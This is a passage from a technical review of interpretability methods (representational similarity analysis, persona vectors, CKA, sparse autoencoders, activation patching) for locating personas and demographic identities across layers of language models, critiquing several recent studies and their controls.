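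Heads still did better than the residual stream in five types when both went through the same selection process. The exception was education and income, where the difference was too small to count (0.54 against 0.51). A head's output has only 128 numbers, so Robbani also tested random 128-number projections of the residual stream. These did no better than the full stream, which suggests that the heads' advantage doesn't come only from their smaller size. Heads probably do better because the few outputs that match the survey get diluted in the stream.

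The best heads are spread from layer 8 to layer 28. Averaging over all the heads in each quarter of the network avoids selecting only the strongest ones. For age and party, the averages were 0.36, 0.47, 0.42 and 0.42 from the first quarter to the last. For race and religion, they rose slowly from 0.09 to 0.17. The first quarter was the weakest for every type, but the later quarters differed by at most 0.07. Reporting only the peak would make the arrangement look much more local than it is.

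One head, number 16 in layer 11, correlated with the survey for all six types, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.67. Robbani noticed it because it kept appearing among the ten best heads for individual types, so its selection wasn't entirely independent of the data.

Robbani repeated the measurements on a second model family, using the same groups, prompts and survey. The models were Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of it trained further to imitate human behaviour. Heads again did better than the residual stream for every type, and race and religion was again the weakest type, failing the test for selection in all three models. The most consistent location was again a general-purpose head, but it was in layer 33 of 36, whereas the corresponding head in Mistral is just over a third of the way through the network.

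### Word similarity and measurement noise

The prompts for two groups of the same type differ only in the words for their attributes, and groups with similar names, such as neighbouring income brackets, may have similar opinions. The model's distances could therefore match the survey just because they reflect the wording of the prompts.

To measure this lexical baseline, Robbani ran the attribute words through a small sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a single vector, and built a third dissimilarity matrix from the results. A partial correlation then removes whatever the word distances can predict. If r(m,s) is the correlation between model and survey, and r(m,w) and r(s,w) are their correlations with the words, the standard formula is

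partial correlation = (r(m,s) − r(m,w) × r(s,w)) ÷ √((1 − r(m,w)²) × (1 − r(s,w)²))

The next table shows this for head 16 of layer 11. Its last column gives the correlation when the prompt also contains a survey question and Robbani records the activation where the answer begins.

| Attributes | Words alone | Head | Head, after removing words | Head, with a question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
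| Age and party | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Race and religion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Word similarity explains little of the match for the two types that combine party with religion or race, but about half of it for education and income. The formula implies that the head's distances for these groups correlate with the word distances at roughly 0.8 or more, so the head follows the wording more closely than it follows the survey. The result for race and religion was no longer significant after the correction (p = 0.056). A stronger language encoder might remove more of the match in every row.

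The last column shows a more serious problem for locating this information while the model answers. In five of the six types, much or most of the match disappears when the prompt includes a question. The high correlations come from prompts that contain only an identity, but people usually use personas in prompts that also ask for something.

Noise limits how high these correlations can go. If independent measurements of the model's matrix correlate at r1 and independent measurements of the survey's matrix correlate at r2, the two matrices can correlate only up to about √(r1 × r2). *COMPASS 2.0* (2026), which applies RSA to psychological questionnaires and speech, uses the same limit. In Robbani's data, the survey distances were almost perfectly repeatable (0.985–0.994), while distances at head 16 of layer 11 were less repeatable across templates (0.72–0.94). The limit was therefore 0.84 to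 0.96, and the head's correlations with the survey were 39 to 74 per cent of it, depending on the type. Most of the shortfall reflects real differences between the model's arrangement and the survey's.

The choice of template mattered most for groups defined partly by race. For race and religion, the correlation at the best head was 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another, so a study with a single template could have reported either figure.

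### Whether the model's answers depend on the match

Robbani also tested whether Mistral's answers depend on the group named in the prompt. The model answered multiple-choice questions from the survey, and Robbani used the probabilities it gave to the answer letters as its predicted distribution of opinions. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt, for example a young Democrat with an older Republican, brought the prediction closer to the new group's real answers by only about 0.004 on the Wasserstein scale. The total error was about 0.37, so the swap reduced it by under 2 per cent. For example, on one question the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, while the model's answers for those groups differed by 1.7.

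The figure depends on the questions. On another set of questions, it was 3.2 per cent overall, ranging from 1.0 per cent for education and income to 9.2 per cent for race and ideology. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral gave 3.9 per cent. Its small shifts more often went in the right direction, but its overall error was nearly twice as large.

If changing the whole identity barely moves the answers, changing one layer can't be expected to move them much. Robbani tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one group into a run with another. Patching only head 16 of layer 11, the head that matched the survey most consistently, never reliably moved the answers towards the other group's real opinions. For race and religion, it moved them the wrong way and did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs of groups tested.

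Patching all 32 heads of layer 11 together, at the tokens that state the identity, had a clear effect for only one identity type, race-and-ideology (p = 0.002), where it produced 42 per cent of the shift from a full identity swap. That type has one of the weakest matches to the survey. The two types with the strongest matches, age-and-party and education-and-income, showed no effect that survived correction for the number of tests. When Robbani patched each layer in turn, no layer had an effect that survived correction for any type.

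The weaker arrangement that appears when a question is present doesn't explain the mismatch. Robbani recomputed the comparison with the correlations from that setting, and across the six types they were almost unrelated to the effect of patching layer 11 (0.03).

These causal results are less firm than the correlations. Each type had 240 combinations of question and group pair, but only 12 distinct pairs, and answers within a pair aren't independent. Robbani therefore based the tests on the 12 pairs, which makes them valid, but they could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The patching covered only Mistral-7B and changed one layer at a time, apart from a test of layers 11 and 18 together, so it could miss information stored across several layers. The letter probabilities may also differ from what the model would write in free text. The race and ideology result still shows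 that a weak profile correlation can go with a detectable causal effect, but the evidence that a strong correlation can go with no effect is much weaker.

Results from linear probes suggest why a good match might be of limited use to the model. Robbani trained probes to predict each group's answers from activations in layer 11, testing each probe on a group left out of its training. The predictions were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But predicting the average of all the other groups' answers to the same question was more accurate still. For age and party, the error was 0.133 with this baseline and 0.211 with the probe. On individual questions, the probes recovered almost none of the groups' ranking from most to least agreement. The arrangement of the groups matches the survey when averaged over hundreds of questions, but it seems too coarse to predict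 which group will favour a particular policy.

### Personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B

RSA can also compare traits instead of people. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, started with 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers in an online quiz. They kept 385 traits, each a scale between two opposites such as warm and cold. Two traits are close in the human matrix if the same characters tend to score highly on both.

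To build the model's matrix, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday situations as characters from either end of each scale. They averaged the activations over each reply and used these averages to calculate one persona vector per trait, running from one end of the scale to the other. They then correlated every pair of vectors. At layer 20, the model's matrix and the human one correlated at 0.765 over 73,920 pairs of traits, and at 0.708 when pairs that people treat as near-synonyms were excluded.

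The correlation peaked at layer 20 with all three kinds of prompt the researchers tried, and it was significant at every layer they reported. Significance is little help in determining location here because there were so many pairs. Shuffling the traits gave correlations with a standard deviation of only 0.0037, so even a correlation of 0.02 would be far outside chance. The position of the peak is more informative, though the evidence comes from one model. Izawa and colleagues also single out layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, but they mean the output of its attention part, whereas Geng and colleagues average the residual stream over the model's own text.

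The prompts may have helped to produce the match. To elicit cunning, the researchers told the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". They chose characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on the trait. If the model's replies as Baelish are also cold and ambitious, the vector for cunning will include some coldness and ambition, and the human matrix will contain the same combination because it includes Baelish's ratings. When the prompts named only the trait, the correlation was 0.635, compared with 0.775 for the usual prompts on the same 220 traits, so character names raise the correlation, but most of it remains without them.

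A high correlation in this study means that the model relates cunning to coldness much as people do. It doesn't show where the model places a particular person. In a second experiment that comes closer to showing this, Geng and colleagues gave the model quoted lines from 256 characters who had not appeared in the earlier prompts. They correlated each character's average activation at layer 20 with every trait vector, which gave each character a personality profile of 385 scores. The median correlation between these profiles and the human ratings was 0.33.

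To test whether the correlation could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the traits, and no shuffle matched the real median. But shuffling traits also removes whatever most characters have in common. If fictional characters tend to be brave and dramatic, and the model gives most dialogue a brave and dramatic profile, the correlation will be positive even if the model can't tell one character from another. Comparing each character's lines with a different character's ratings would show how much of the 0.33 is specific to the individual.

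### Why a positive correlation needs a control

A study of brain recordings shows how much difference a control can make. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) used activations from eight small language models to predict brain activity in people listening to speech or watching films. Each electrode or group of sensors had a score for how well the model predicted its activity, and these scores formed a profile. Jia compared this profile with one from the brain recordings themselves. RSA compares dissimilarity matrices rather than lists of scores, but the same problem can arise there.

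| Dataset | Similarity for the language models | Similarity for the best control |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| MEG-MASC | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Podcast ECoG | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The similarities for the language models were positive in all three datasets, but the best control matched the brain profile about three times as well as the real models did. The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, features shifted in time, and features from text with its words shuffled. Jia concludes that the positive similarities aren't evidence that the models and the brain share organisation.

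The comparison is harsh because it uses the highest of several control scores. If the real model and five controls were equally good, noise alone would usually put one of the controls ahead. The size of the gap therefore exaggerates how badly the models did, but a small positive similarity still needs a baseline.

A control for identities should go through the same steps as the real measurement. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does this for the meanings of words. At every layer of several language models, it correlates the similarities between words with five reference matrices, including two from the older language tools FastText and BERT. *COMPASS 2.0* works out what pattern the wording of questionnaire items would produce on its own. A researcher studying Ada and her companions could plot the correlation with the trait ratings next to the correlation with a lexical baseline.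 If both rose at the same layer, the rise would be weak evidence about character.

### Distance from a single persona

Some studies measure how far each persona lies from one reference persona, then correlate those distances with a score for each persona's behaviour. With 22 personas, this uses 22 distances, whereas RSA would use the 231 distances between pairs of personas. The correlation doesn't show whether the personas are in the right places relative to each other, because a pirate and a judge could lie equally far from the reference in opposite directions.

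*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) used the default assistant as the reference. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. The same model, as the default assistant, then judged whether it had written them. It identified the librarian's summaries as its own far more often than the pirate's.

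The further a persona's activations were from the assistant's, the less often the assistant claimed its text. The correlation was strongest at layer 5, counting from 0, at −0.88. But its size stayed between 0.74 and 0.88 at every layer from 0 to 79. With only 22 personas, the usual 95 per cent interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.73 to 0.95, so this small variation gives little reason to prefer one layer to another. (Correlations at different layers share the same personas, so a direct comparison between two layers would be more precise than this interval suggests.)

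The correlation is already high at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, so the distances may partly reflect how unusual the words "pirate" and "dragon" are compared with "librarian". G. doesn't report a lexical baseline that would test this.

The result also depends on the choice of reference. When one persona judged another's text, the distance between the two poorly predicted whether the judge claimed the text. The correlation averaged −0.26 and ranged from −0.74 when Shakespeare was the judge to 0.29 for the conspiracy theorist. The strong correlation for the assistant therefore doesn't show that distances between personas generally predict how the model behaves.

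G. suspects that the first 20 to 30 layers are mainly responsible for recognising the model's own text. The evidence comes partly from an experiment that changed activations across layers 0–28 along a direction related to how predictable the text is. Large changes could make the model claim or deny having written almost any summary. But the experiment changed all those layers together, and the direction tracked predictability instead of identity, so it doesn't locate the personas either.

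### Curves that rise together

A third kind of correlation treats layers as the data points. For example, a researcher might measure the distance between Ada and the pirate at each of 32 layers, measure how well each layer predicts the next word, and find that the two measurements correlate at 0.97. This seems like strong evidence that the model uses the difference between Ada and the pirate to choose its words.

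Almost any two curves that rise with depth correlate strongly. The layer number and its square have a correlation of 0.97 over layers 1 to 32, and neither contains any information about a model. Since activation norms usually grow with depth, the raw distance between the activations for any two prompts tends to correlate with anything else that increases from layer to layer.

Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. Shuffling the layers to obtain a p-value would ignore this overlap, which is the mistake that *Dismantling the Mantel tests* warns about.

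Correlating the changes from one layer to the next is a stricter test. In the example with squares, the layer number always rises by 1, so its changes are constant and can't correlate with anything. For Ada and the pirate, the researcher would need to show that the distance between them grows most at the layers where prediction improves most, and that the distance between two ships' names doesn't follow the same pattern.

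## Where persona directions change between layers

Researchers can compute a persona vector at every layer and look for the layer where it changes direction. For example, Ada's vector might point roughly the same way from layer 5 to layer 15, turn sharply at layer 16 and then stay steady, which would suggest that layer 16 adds something new about her. Researchers can also compare a model's activations with and without a system prompt to find the layers where the two diverge.

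### How a persona vector turns

The cosine similarity between the persona vectors at layers l and m is

similarity(l, m) = v(l) · v(m) ÷ (|v(l)| × |v(m)|)

Computing the similarity between the persona vectors from every pair of layers gives a square heatmap. If the vector changes direction once, the heatmap has two blocks of high similarity, one for the layers before the change and one for the layers after it.

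Vectors from different layers are comparable because all the layers add to the same residual stream, so the persona vector grows by addition too:

v(l+1) = v(l) + persona difference in the attention output + persona difference in the MLP output

The vector v(l) turns when a layer adds a difference that points in another direction and is long compared with v(l). Suppose Ada's vector is (4, 0) and a layer adds (0, 3). The result is (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old vector. If her vector had been (40, 0), the same addition would give 0.997. Because v(l) tends to get longer with depth, late layers can add as much as earlier ones and still barely turn it.

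### Attention layers 20 and 14

Izawa and colleagues applied this measure to six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), humour, passion and a defeatist character they call "loser". For each trait, they contrasted five system prompts that ask for it with five that ask for neutral or opposite behaviour, averaging the activations over the replies at the input and output of every attention and MLP sublayer.

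The persona direction in the residual stream changed gradually in the early layers. It turned sharply when the attention block in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, or layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, added its output, and then stayed nearly constant through the final layer. Before the turn, neighbouring attention blocks and MLPs added persona vectors that pointed in opposite directions, so they probably partly cancelled each other. After the turn, their vectors were almost at right angles.

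A sharp turn could also be a general feature of the model at that depth. To check, the researchers averaged activations over replies to 1,000 ordinary questions and compared those averages across layers. Llama showed no turn at layer 14. Qwen's heatmap somewhat resembled the persona heatmap, but the changes were weaker.

The ordinary averages are an imperfect control because, unlike persona vectors, they still contain the component that all activations at a layer share, which can hide a change in direction between layers. A fairer control would be the difference vector for an unrelated change to the prompt, such as a new name for Ada's ship.

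The researchers also tested the layers by steering. They multiplied each part's own persona vector by 2.5 and added it to that part's output while the model ran under neutral prompts. They report that trait scores rose substantially only at attention layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama, except for hallucination in Qwen, which rose at layer 19. However, in their next experiment they list layers 15 and 19 of Qwen among those with significant amplification, so the effect seems less confined than they first reported.

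The steering result is not fully independent of the heatmap either, because both depend on the length of the persona vector that each part of the model adds. A longer vector changes the direction of the residual stream more, and it also produces a larger push in the steering test, where the coefficient multiplies that same vector. Steering every part with vectors of equal length would show whether layer 20 is special in the direction it adds or only in the amount.

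Within the chosen layer, Izawa and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads. The attention output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so they scored each head by

score of head i = (persona vector of head i's contribution) · (persona vector of the whole attention output)

The scores of all the heads add up to the squared length of the attention part's persona vector. Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama, scored highly for every trait, and the researchers call them style modulation heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer, so the label "head 28" implies that the numbering starts at 1. But one list for Llama includes both head 0 and head 32, which is impossible with 32 heads per layer. The layer numbers may therefore also be off by one relative to other studies.

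Zeroing the high-scoring heads gave further evidence that they matter. With a persona prompt in place, zeroing those in Qwen's layers 20, 15 and 19, in that order, cut the trait scores sharply, while zeroing random heads did not. Zeroing heads in layers 24 and 18 had almost no effect, but the researchers did this last, when the scores had already fallen.

The single turn did not appear in two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, the persona vectors changed direction several times, at layers that depended on the trait, and steering worked at six attention layers between 18 and 28. Qwen3-30B-A3B had no sharp turn, and steering worked best at layer 27, 32 or 39, depending on the trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread the function over more layers, or that the results may differ because the architectures do. The evidence for one turning point therefore comes from two models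 and six traits, and none of the traits is a named identity like Ada.

### Comparing runs with centred kernel alignment

Suppose a user asks Ada a question of ten tokens. A researcher records the activations of those ten tokens at one layer, first without a system prompt and then with Ada's. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per token. After subtracting the mean of each column, the linear version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

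CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent calculation takes the dot product of every pair of tokens in each run and then computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of dot products. CKA is 1 if the prompt leaves the arrangement of the tokens unchanged and 0 if the two arrangements have nothing in common.

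In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured CKA in 17 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 questions and 20 system prompts (one of them empty). They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA with the no-prompt run fell below 0.95. The next table gives the average share of changed layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
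|---|---|---|
| Persona | A grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | A medical doctor specialising in cardiology | 26.2% |
| Safety | Always refuse requests related to violence | 7.3% |
| Minimal | You are an AI | 4.9% |

Ada's prompt, "You are a ship's doctor", resembles the domain prompts, which also assign roles, so the figure of 50.3 per cent probably overstates the effect it would have. Two of the four persona prompts also specify the form of the reply. The Shakespearean actor prompt, which requires iambic pentameter, changed 61 per cent of layers, and the programmer prompt, which requires only code, changed 54 per cent. The kindergarten teacher prompt changed 36 per cent. The measure may therefore depend more on the style a prompt requires than on the character it describes.

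Over all the prompts, the share of changed layers varied just as much between models, from 3.6 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.8 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. The changed layers formed continuous bands whose positions differed between models. CKA fell most steeply within the first 6 per cent of the network in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and within the last 6 per cent in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and the Qwen2.5 models below 72 billion parameters.

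Izawa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's persona vectors change direction most at layer 20 of 28, while Usama and Chang found that its centered kernel alignment (CKA) falls most steeply in the last two layers. The results are compatible because the first study averaged over the tokens of replies, while the second compared the prompt and question before any reply and included prompts unrelated to personas.

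CKA also cannot detect a shift that is the same at every token. If Ada's prompt added one vector to every token of the question, subtracting the column means would remove it and CKA would be exactly 1. Steering usually adds a fixed vector at every token in this way, and it can change behaviour a great deal. A layer could therefore carry a strong persona shift and still count as unchanged.

Usama and Chang's main conclusion about safety prompts is that models register the instructions without acting deeply on them. They infer this because linear probes could tell the five types of prompt apart with over 85 per cent accuracy at every layer of the 14 smaller models, although safety prompts barely changed CKA. But the results would look the same if a safety prompt shifted every token's representation by the same vector and later layers then used that vector, which weakens the conclusion.

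The 0.95 threshold creates a separate problem because it is not a natural boundary between changed and unchanged layers. In comparisons under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a spread of 0.003. The paper places the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures give about 16, which is still too many for noise to explain the changed layers. In OLMo-2-7B, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the share of layers marked as changed from 55 to 82 per cent, a difference of about nine layers. The choice of threshold hardly affects which models rank highest. But it can mark a boundary where nothing abrupt has happened, such as when CKA drifts from 0.96 to 0.94 between two neighbouring layers.

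### A patching check that 16 models pass

To test whether the changed layers affect behaviour, Usama and Chang ran each model with a system prompt and replaced the activations at five layers with those from a run without the system prompt. They did this once for the five most-changed layers, which had the lowest CKA, and once for the five least-changed layers, which had the highest. They gave each model ten coding tasks and measured the fraction of lines in the reply that looked like code. A model passed if replacing the most-changed layers altered this fraction by at least 0.01 more than replacing the least-changed layers did.

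Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest models, the effect was above 0.42 for the most-changed layers and below 0.03 for the least-changed. If every model had an even chance of passing, 16 or more would pass about once in 7,000 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, even though several models come from the same families.

It is harder to explain why the most-changed layers had the larger effect. By design, they received the replacements that differed most from the original activations, and a larger change usually affects the output more at any layer. Depth also matters, because replacing the activation at the final layer with one from the no-prompt run automatically gives the no-prompt prediction, whichever layer produced the difference between the runs. In the many models where CKA falls most steeply near the end, the most-changed layers probably include the last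 few. A better control would make equally large replacements at the same depth, for example with activations from a run under an unrelated prompt.

The outcome is also a poor measure of persona. A reply can contain less code because the model has stopped acting as a programmer or because the replacement has broken its text, and the check counts both increases and decreases in code. A margin of 0.01 is one line in a hundred, averaged over only ten questions.

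For some models, the check mostly tests layers that the threshold did not pick out. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the 28 layers (3.6 per cent) fell below the 0.95 threshold, so at least four of the five "most-changed" layers were above it, yet the model still passed. The check supports the claim that layers with low CKA tend to matter more for the form of the output, but it can't show which of them would matter for keeping Ada in character.

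### What persona features contain at three depths

A persona vector can change direction between layers because the model adds a different kind of information about the persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-IT using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A direction and its strength are together called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable idea.

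The model answered emotional messages as the default assistant and as four personas: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. It also wrote stories about other characters. The researchers recorded features from layers 9, 17 and 22 at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rarely active, that were about equally active in every setting, or that disappeared when they reworded the prompt. They then amplified and suppressed each remaining feature and had another model describe how the text changed.

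| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Make the text more literary | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| Set a tone, such as childlike or formal | 5% | 21% | 18% |
| Introduce a concept, such as teaching or machinery | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| Bring out the assistant | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Number shared by the assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |

At layer 9, many features affect what kind of text the model is producing. Amplifying some of them makes the assistant interrupt a role to comment on how it would play the part. Another feature is active when characters speak, and suppressing it makes the reply sound like the assistant again. It was active in 4 per cent of the assistant's samples, 45 per cent of Jane's and at least 97 per cent for each of the other three personas. By layer 17, the personas have recognisable tones and subjects, such as "friendly"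 and "teacher" for Jane. The features at layer 22 are narrower still, and one represents Gemma as a language model made by Google.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of assistant features but diverge from it more in later layers. If Ada followed this pattern, early layers would represent that the model is playing a character, and later layers would add medical and nautical vocabulary. This added content would change the direction of her persona vector.

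Part of the trend may come from the method. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the researchers could not follow one feature from layer 9 to layer 22, and a later dictionary might split a broad idea into several narrow features. They also named the features by their effects on the text, and a push at an earlier layer has more layers left in which to change the whole form of a reply (about 25 after layer 9, compared with about 12 after layer 22). The researchers measured only three layers, so they can't tell whether the shift from general to specific features is gradual or sudden.

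### Turning without losing information

A vector can turn sharply between layers and still keep the earlier information. Suppose Ada's vector is (4, 0) at layer 9, where the first number marks that the model is playing a character. Later layers add (0, 30), which represents her tone and vocabulary. The result, (4, 30), has a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the old vector, but the first number is still 4, so a probe that reads it would work as well as before.

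The model could also represent the same information along a different direction at the next layer. If Ada and the pirate lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at one layer and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the next, they are as far apart as before, and a probe trained at the new layer would separate them just as well. The cosine similarity between the two layers' difference vectors is 0, which suggests a complete change, but CKA between the layers would be 1 because rotations don't affect it.

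The choice of measure matters so much partly because some measures allow for rotation and others do not. In Usama and Chang's data, CKA correlated at 0.99 with another measure that allows for rotation, but at only 0.03 with the cosine similarity of the raw activations. Two researchers using different measures on the same activations could therefore produce almost unrelated rankings of how much each layer changes.

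Conversely, a layer can have a large effect even when its input and output point in almost the same direction. Some methods for shrinking models assume otherwise and delete the layers with the highest cosine similarity between input and output. But suppose a layer changes an activation from (100, −1) to (100, 1), and the sign of the second number determines, in a later layer, whether the model answers as Ada or as the assistant. The cosine similarity is 0.9998, but the change switches the persona. Removing a layer and measuring the effect on the output, as Lad and colleagues did, is a more direct test of its importance.

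### Reporting an interval of layers

*The Concept Allocation Zone* proposes reporting intervals of layers instead of a single best layer. It plots separation relative to spread across the layers and divides the network at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each interval's score depends on its width, how far its peak stands out and how much of the variation at the peak lies along one direction.

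Across 35 models and seven concepts, including sentiment and negation, the method found an average of 2.2 intervals per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the concept of temporal order had peaks at layers 4 and 12, counting from 0. A researcher who reported only the highest peak would have missed the one at layer 4.

When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the directions that separated its two groups were quite different at the two depths. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The paper leaves open whether these are two separate representations or one that rotates gradually. It also cites a follow-up study in which the low points between peaks did not reliably fall at the layers where the direction changed. An interval based on separation can therefore have different boundaries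 from one based on direction.

The intervals also depend on thresholds. Lowering the minimum height for a peak from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent of the maximum raised the number of intervals in GPT-2 XL from 7 to 10 across the seven concepts. The intervals cover every layer by construction, and the one for causation in GPT-2 XL spans all 48. Saying that a layer belongs to a concept's interval therefore means little without the interval's width and score.

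The intervals also do not reliably identify where to intervene. The paper predicted that the middle of an interval would be the best place to remove a concept, but its tests did not support this. It also predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models. The first version reported such an order in all 26 models tested, but the author could not reproduce it in the second version, from August 2026. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when he located each concept by its highest-scoring interval and 0.43 when he used its tallest peak.

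None of the seven concepts is a persona, but the same approach could make results about Ada easier to compare. A researcher could publish the whole curve, the range of layers where the measure stays close to its maximum, and how much that range changes with a stricter or looser cut-off. "Layers 14 to 22, or 16 to 20 with a stricter cut-off" is more informative than "layer 18", and other researchers could check it against a second measure.

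## Activation patching

A layer can separate identities, enlarge the differences between them or rotate a persona vector without affecting what the model writes. Activation patching tests directly for an effect on the output. Robbani used it on survey groups, and Usama and Chang used it to check the layers that system prompts change.

### Copying one activation between two runs

Suppose one prompt reads "You are Ada, a ship's doctor. What is your name?" and a second is identical except that "Max" replaces "Ada". If each name is a single token, all the other tokens have the same positions in both prompts. In both runs, the reply so far is "My name is", and the model is about to predict the next token.

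The researcher runs the Ada prompt, called the donor, and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the Max prompt, called the recipient, and replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one. The rest of the model computes as usual from the altered activation.

The researcher also needs a number, m, that summarises the output. A common choice uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. Here m could be the logit of "Ada" minus the logit of "Max". The normalised effect is then

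effect = (m in the patched run − m in the recipient run) ÷ (m in the donor run − m in the recipient run)

If m is 6 in the Ada run, −4 in the Max run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch left m unchanged, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's value. The effect can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

A patch can replace the whole residual stream at a token or only the output of one attention block, MLP or attention head. Patching the stream at layer 20 can change the model's answer from Max to Ada even if only earlier layers computed information about them. Patching one component's output instead tests what that component adds.

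### What the architecture fixes in advance

Some results of patching the residual stream follow from the design of the model. The two prompts differ in one token, so replacing the embedding of "Max" with the embedding of "Ada" turns the second prompt into the first. Every later activation then matches the donor run, so the effect is exactly 1.

The next-token prediction depends only on the last layer's output at the final token, which the model normalises and multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Replacing that output with the donor's therefore reproduces the donor's prediction, and the effect is again exactly 1.

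The opposite combinations give exactly 0. Replacing the final token's embedding changes nothing because it is the same in both runs. Replacing the last layer's output at the name can't change the prediction because no later layer uses it.

| Token patched | Embedding | Output of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 1 | 0 |
| The final token | 0 | 1 |

These values hold for any two such prompts with different outputs, even in a model with random weights. The largest effects will therefore tend to appear early in the network when a study patches only the name, and late when it patches only the final token.

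Patching the middle layers can show how information moves from the name to the final token. A patch at the name after layer 12 can't change what attention copied to other tokens in earlier layers. If the effect at the name falls from 0.9 to 0.2 between layers 12 and 16, while the effect at the final token rises from 0.1 to 0.7, attention in those layers probably moved the information from the name to the final token. If the effect at the name falls well before the effect at the final token rises, tokens in between, such as "doctor" or the question mark, probably hold the information for a while, and the researcher should patch those too.

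The exact match at the final token holds for only one prediction, because later tokens still attend to what the model stored during the Max run. This probably also limited the effect of Xu's transplant at the last prompt token.

### One changed word in a multiple-choice test

Poonia and Jain patched small models as they answered MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The system prompt told the model that it was, for example, "an Asian student" or "a good student". The researchers chose ten pairs of identities, two of which contrasted a student with the default "helpful assistant". For each pair, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as the donor and incorrectly as the recipient, which left between 71 and 300 questions. They measured

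effect = change in the logit of the correct letter − average change in the logits of all four letters

In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the output of MLPs 1–3 or attention layers 9–11 at every token had a consistently larger effect than replacing other parts. Results were similar in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B, replacing the output of MLP 18 or the first attention layer also had a large effect, which the researchers don't explain. They number layers from 0 when identifying attention heads, but it isn't clear whether they do the same for MLPs.

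The researchers also separated direct from indirect effects. To measure a part's direct effect, they let the recipient run finish and then exchanged only that part's contribution to the final sum, so the change could not affect any other layer. Only MLPs near the end had a direct effect, so the early MLPs influence the answer entirely through later layers.

Poonia and Jain propose that early MLPs build up information about the identity at the identity token, and that middle attention layers then use it. In Llama 3.2 1B, several attention heads in layers 9 to 13 attended more strongly to racial identities than to other identities. When the researchers ran the model as an Asian student but replaced early MLP outputs with those from a run as a good student, these heads attended much less to the identity token.

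Patching the identity token alone in the first MLP had nearly the same effect as patching every token, but this is weaker support than it seems. At this depth, the other tokens have had only one attention step to pick up anything about the identity, so they can hardly differ between the runs. The rapid fading of the single-token effect after the first MLP is more interesting, because the effect of patching all tokens stayed high for the next MLP or two. This suggests that the difference had already begun to spread to other tokens by the second or third layer.

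It is also unclear how much the experiment reveals about character. On 313 questions, the model was right as either the Asian or the Indian student and wrong as the other, with a nearly even split (164 to 149). On most of these questions, two answers probably had almost equal scores, so any small change to the prompt could have changed which one the model chose. Swapping two words unrelated to identity might point to the same MLPs and attention layers.

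### Clues about the user, patched at the last token

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied the user's identity rather than the model's. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one neutral and one with hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. Some hints changed the recommendations in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

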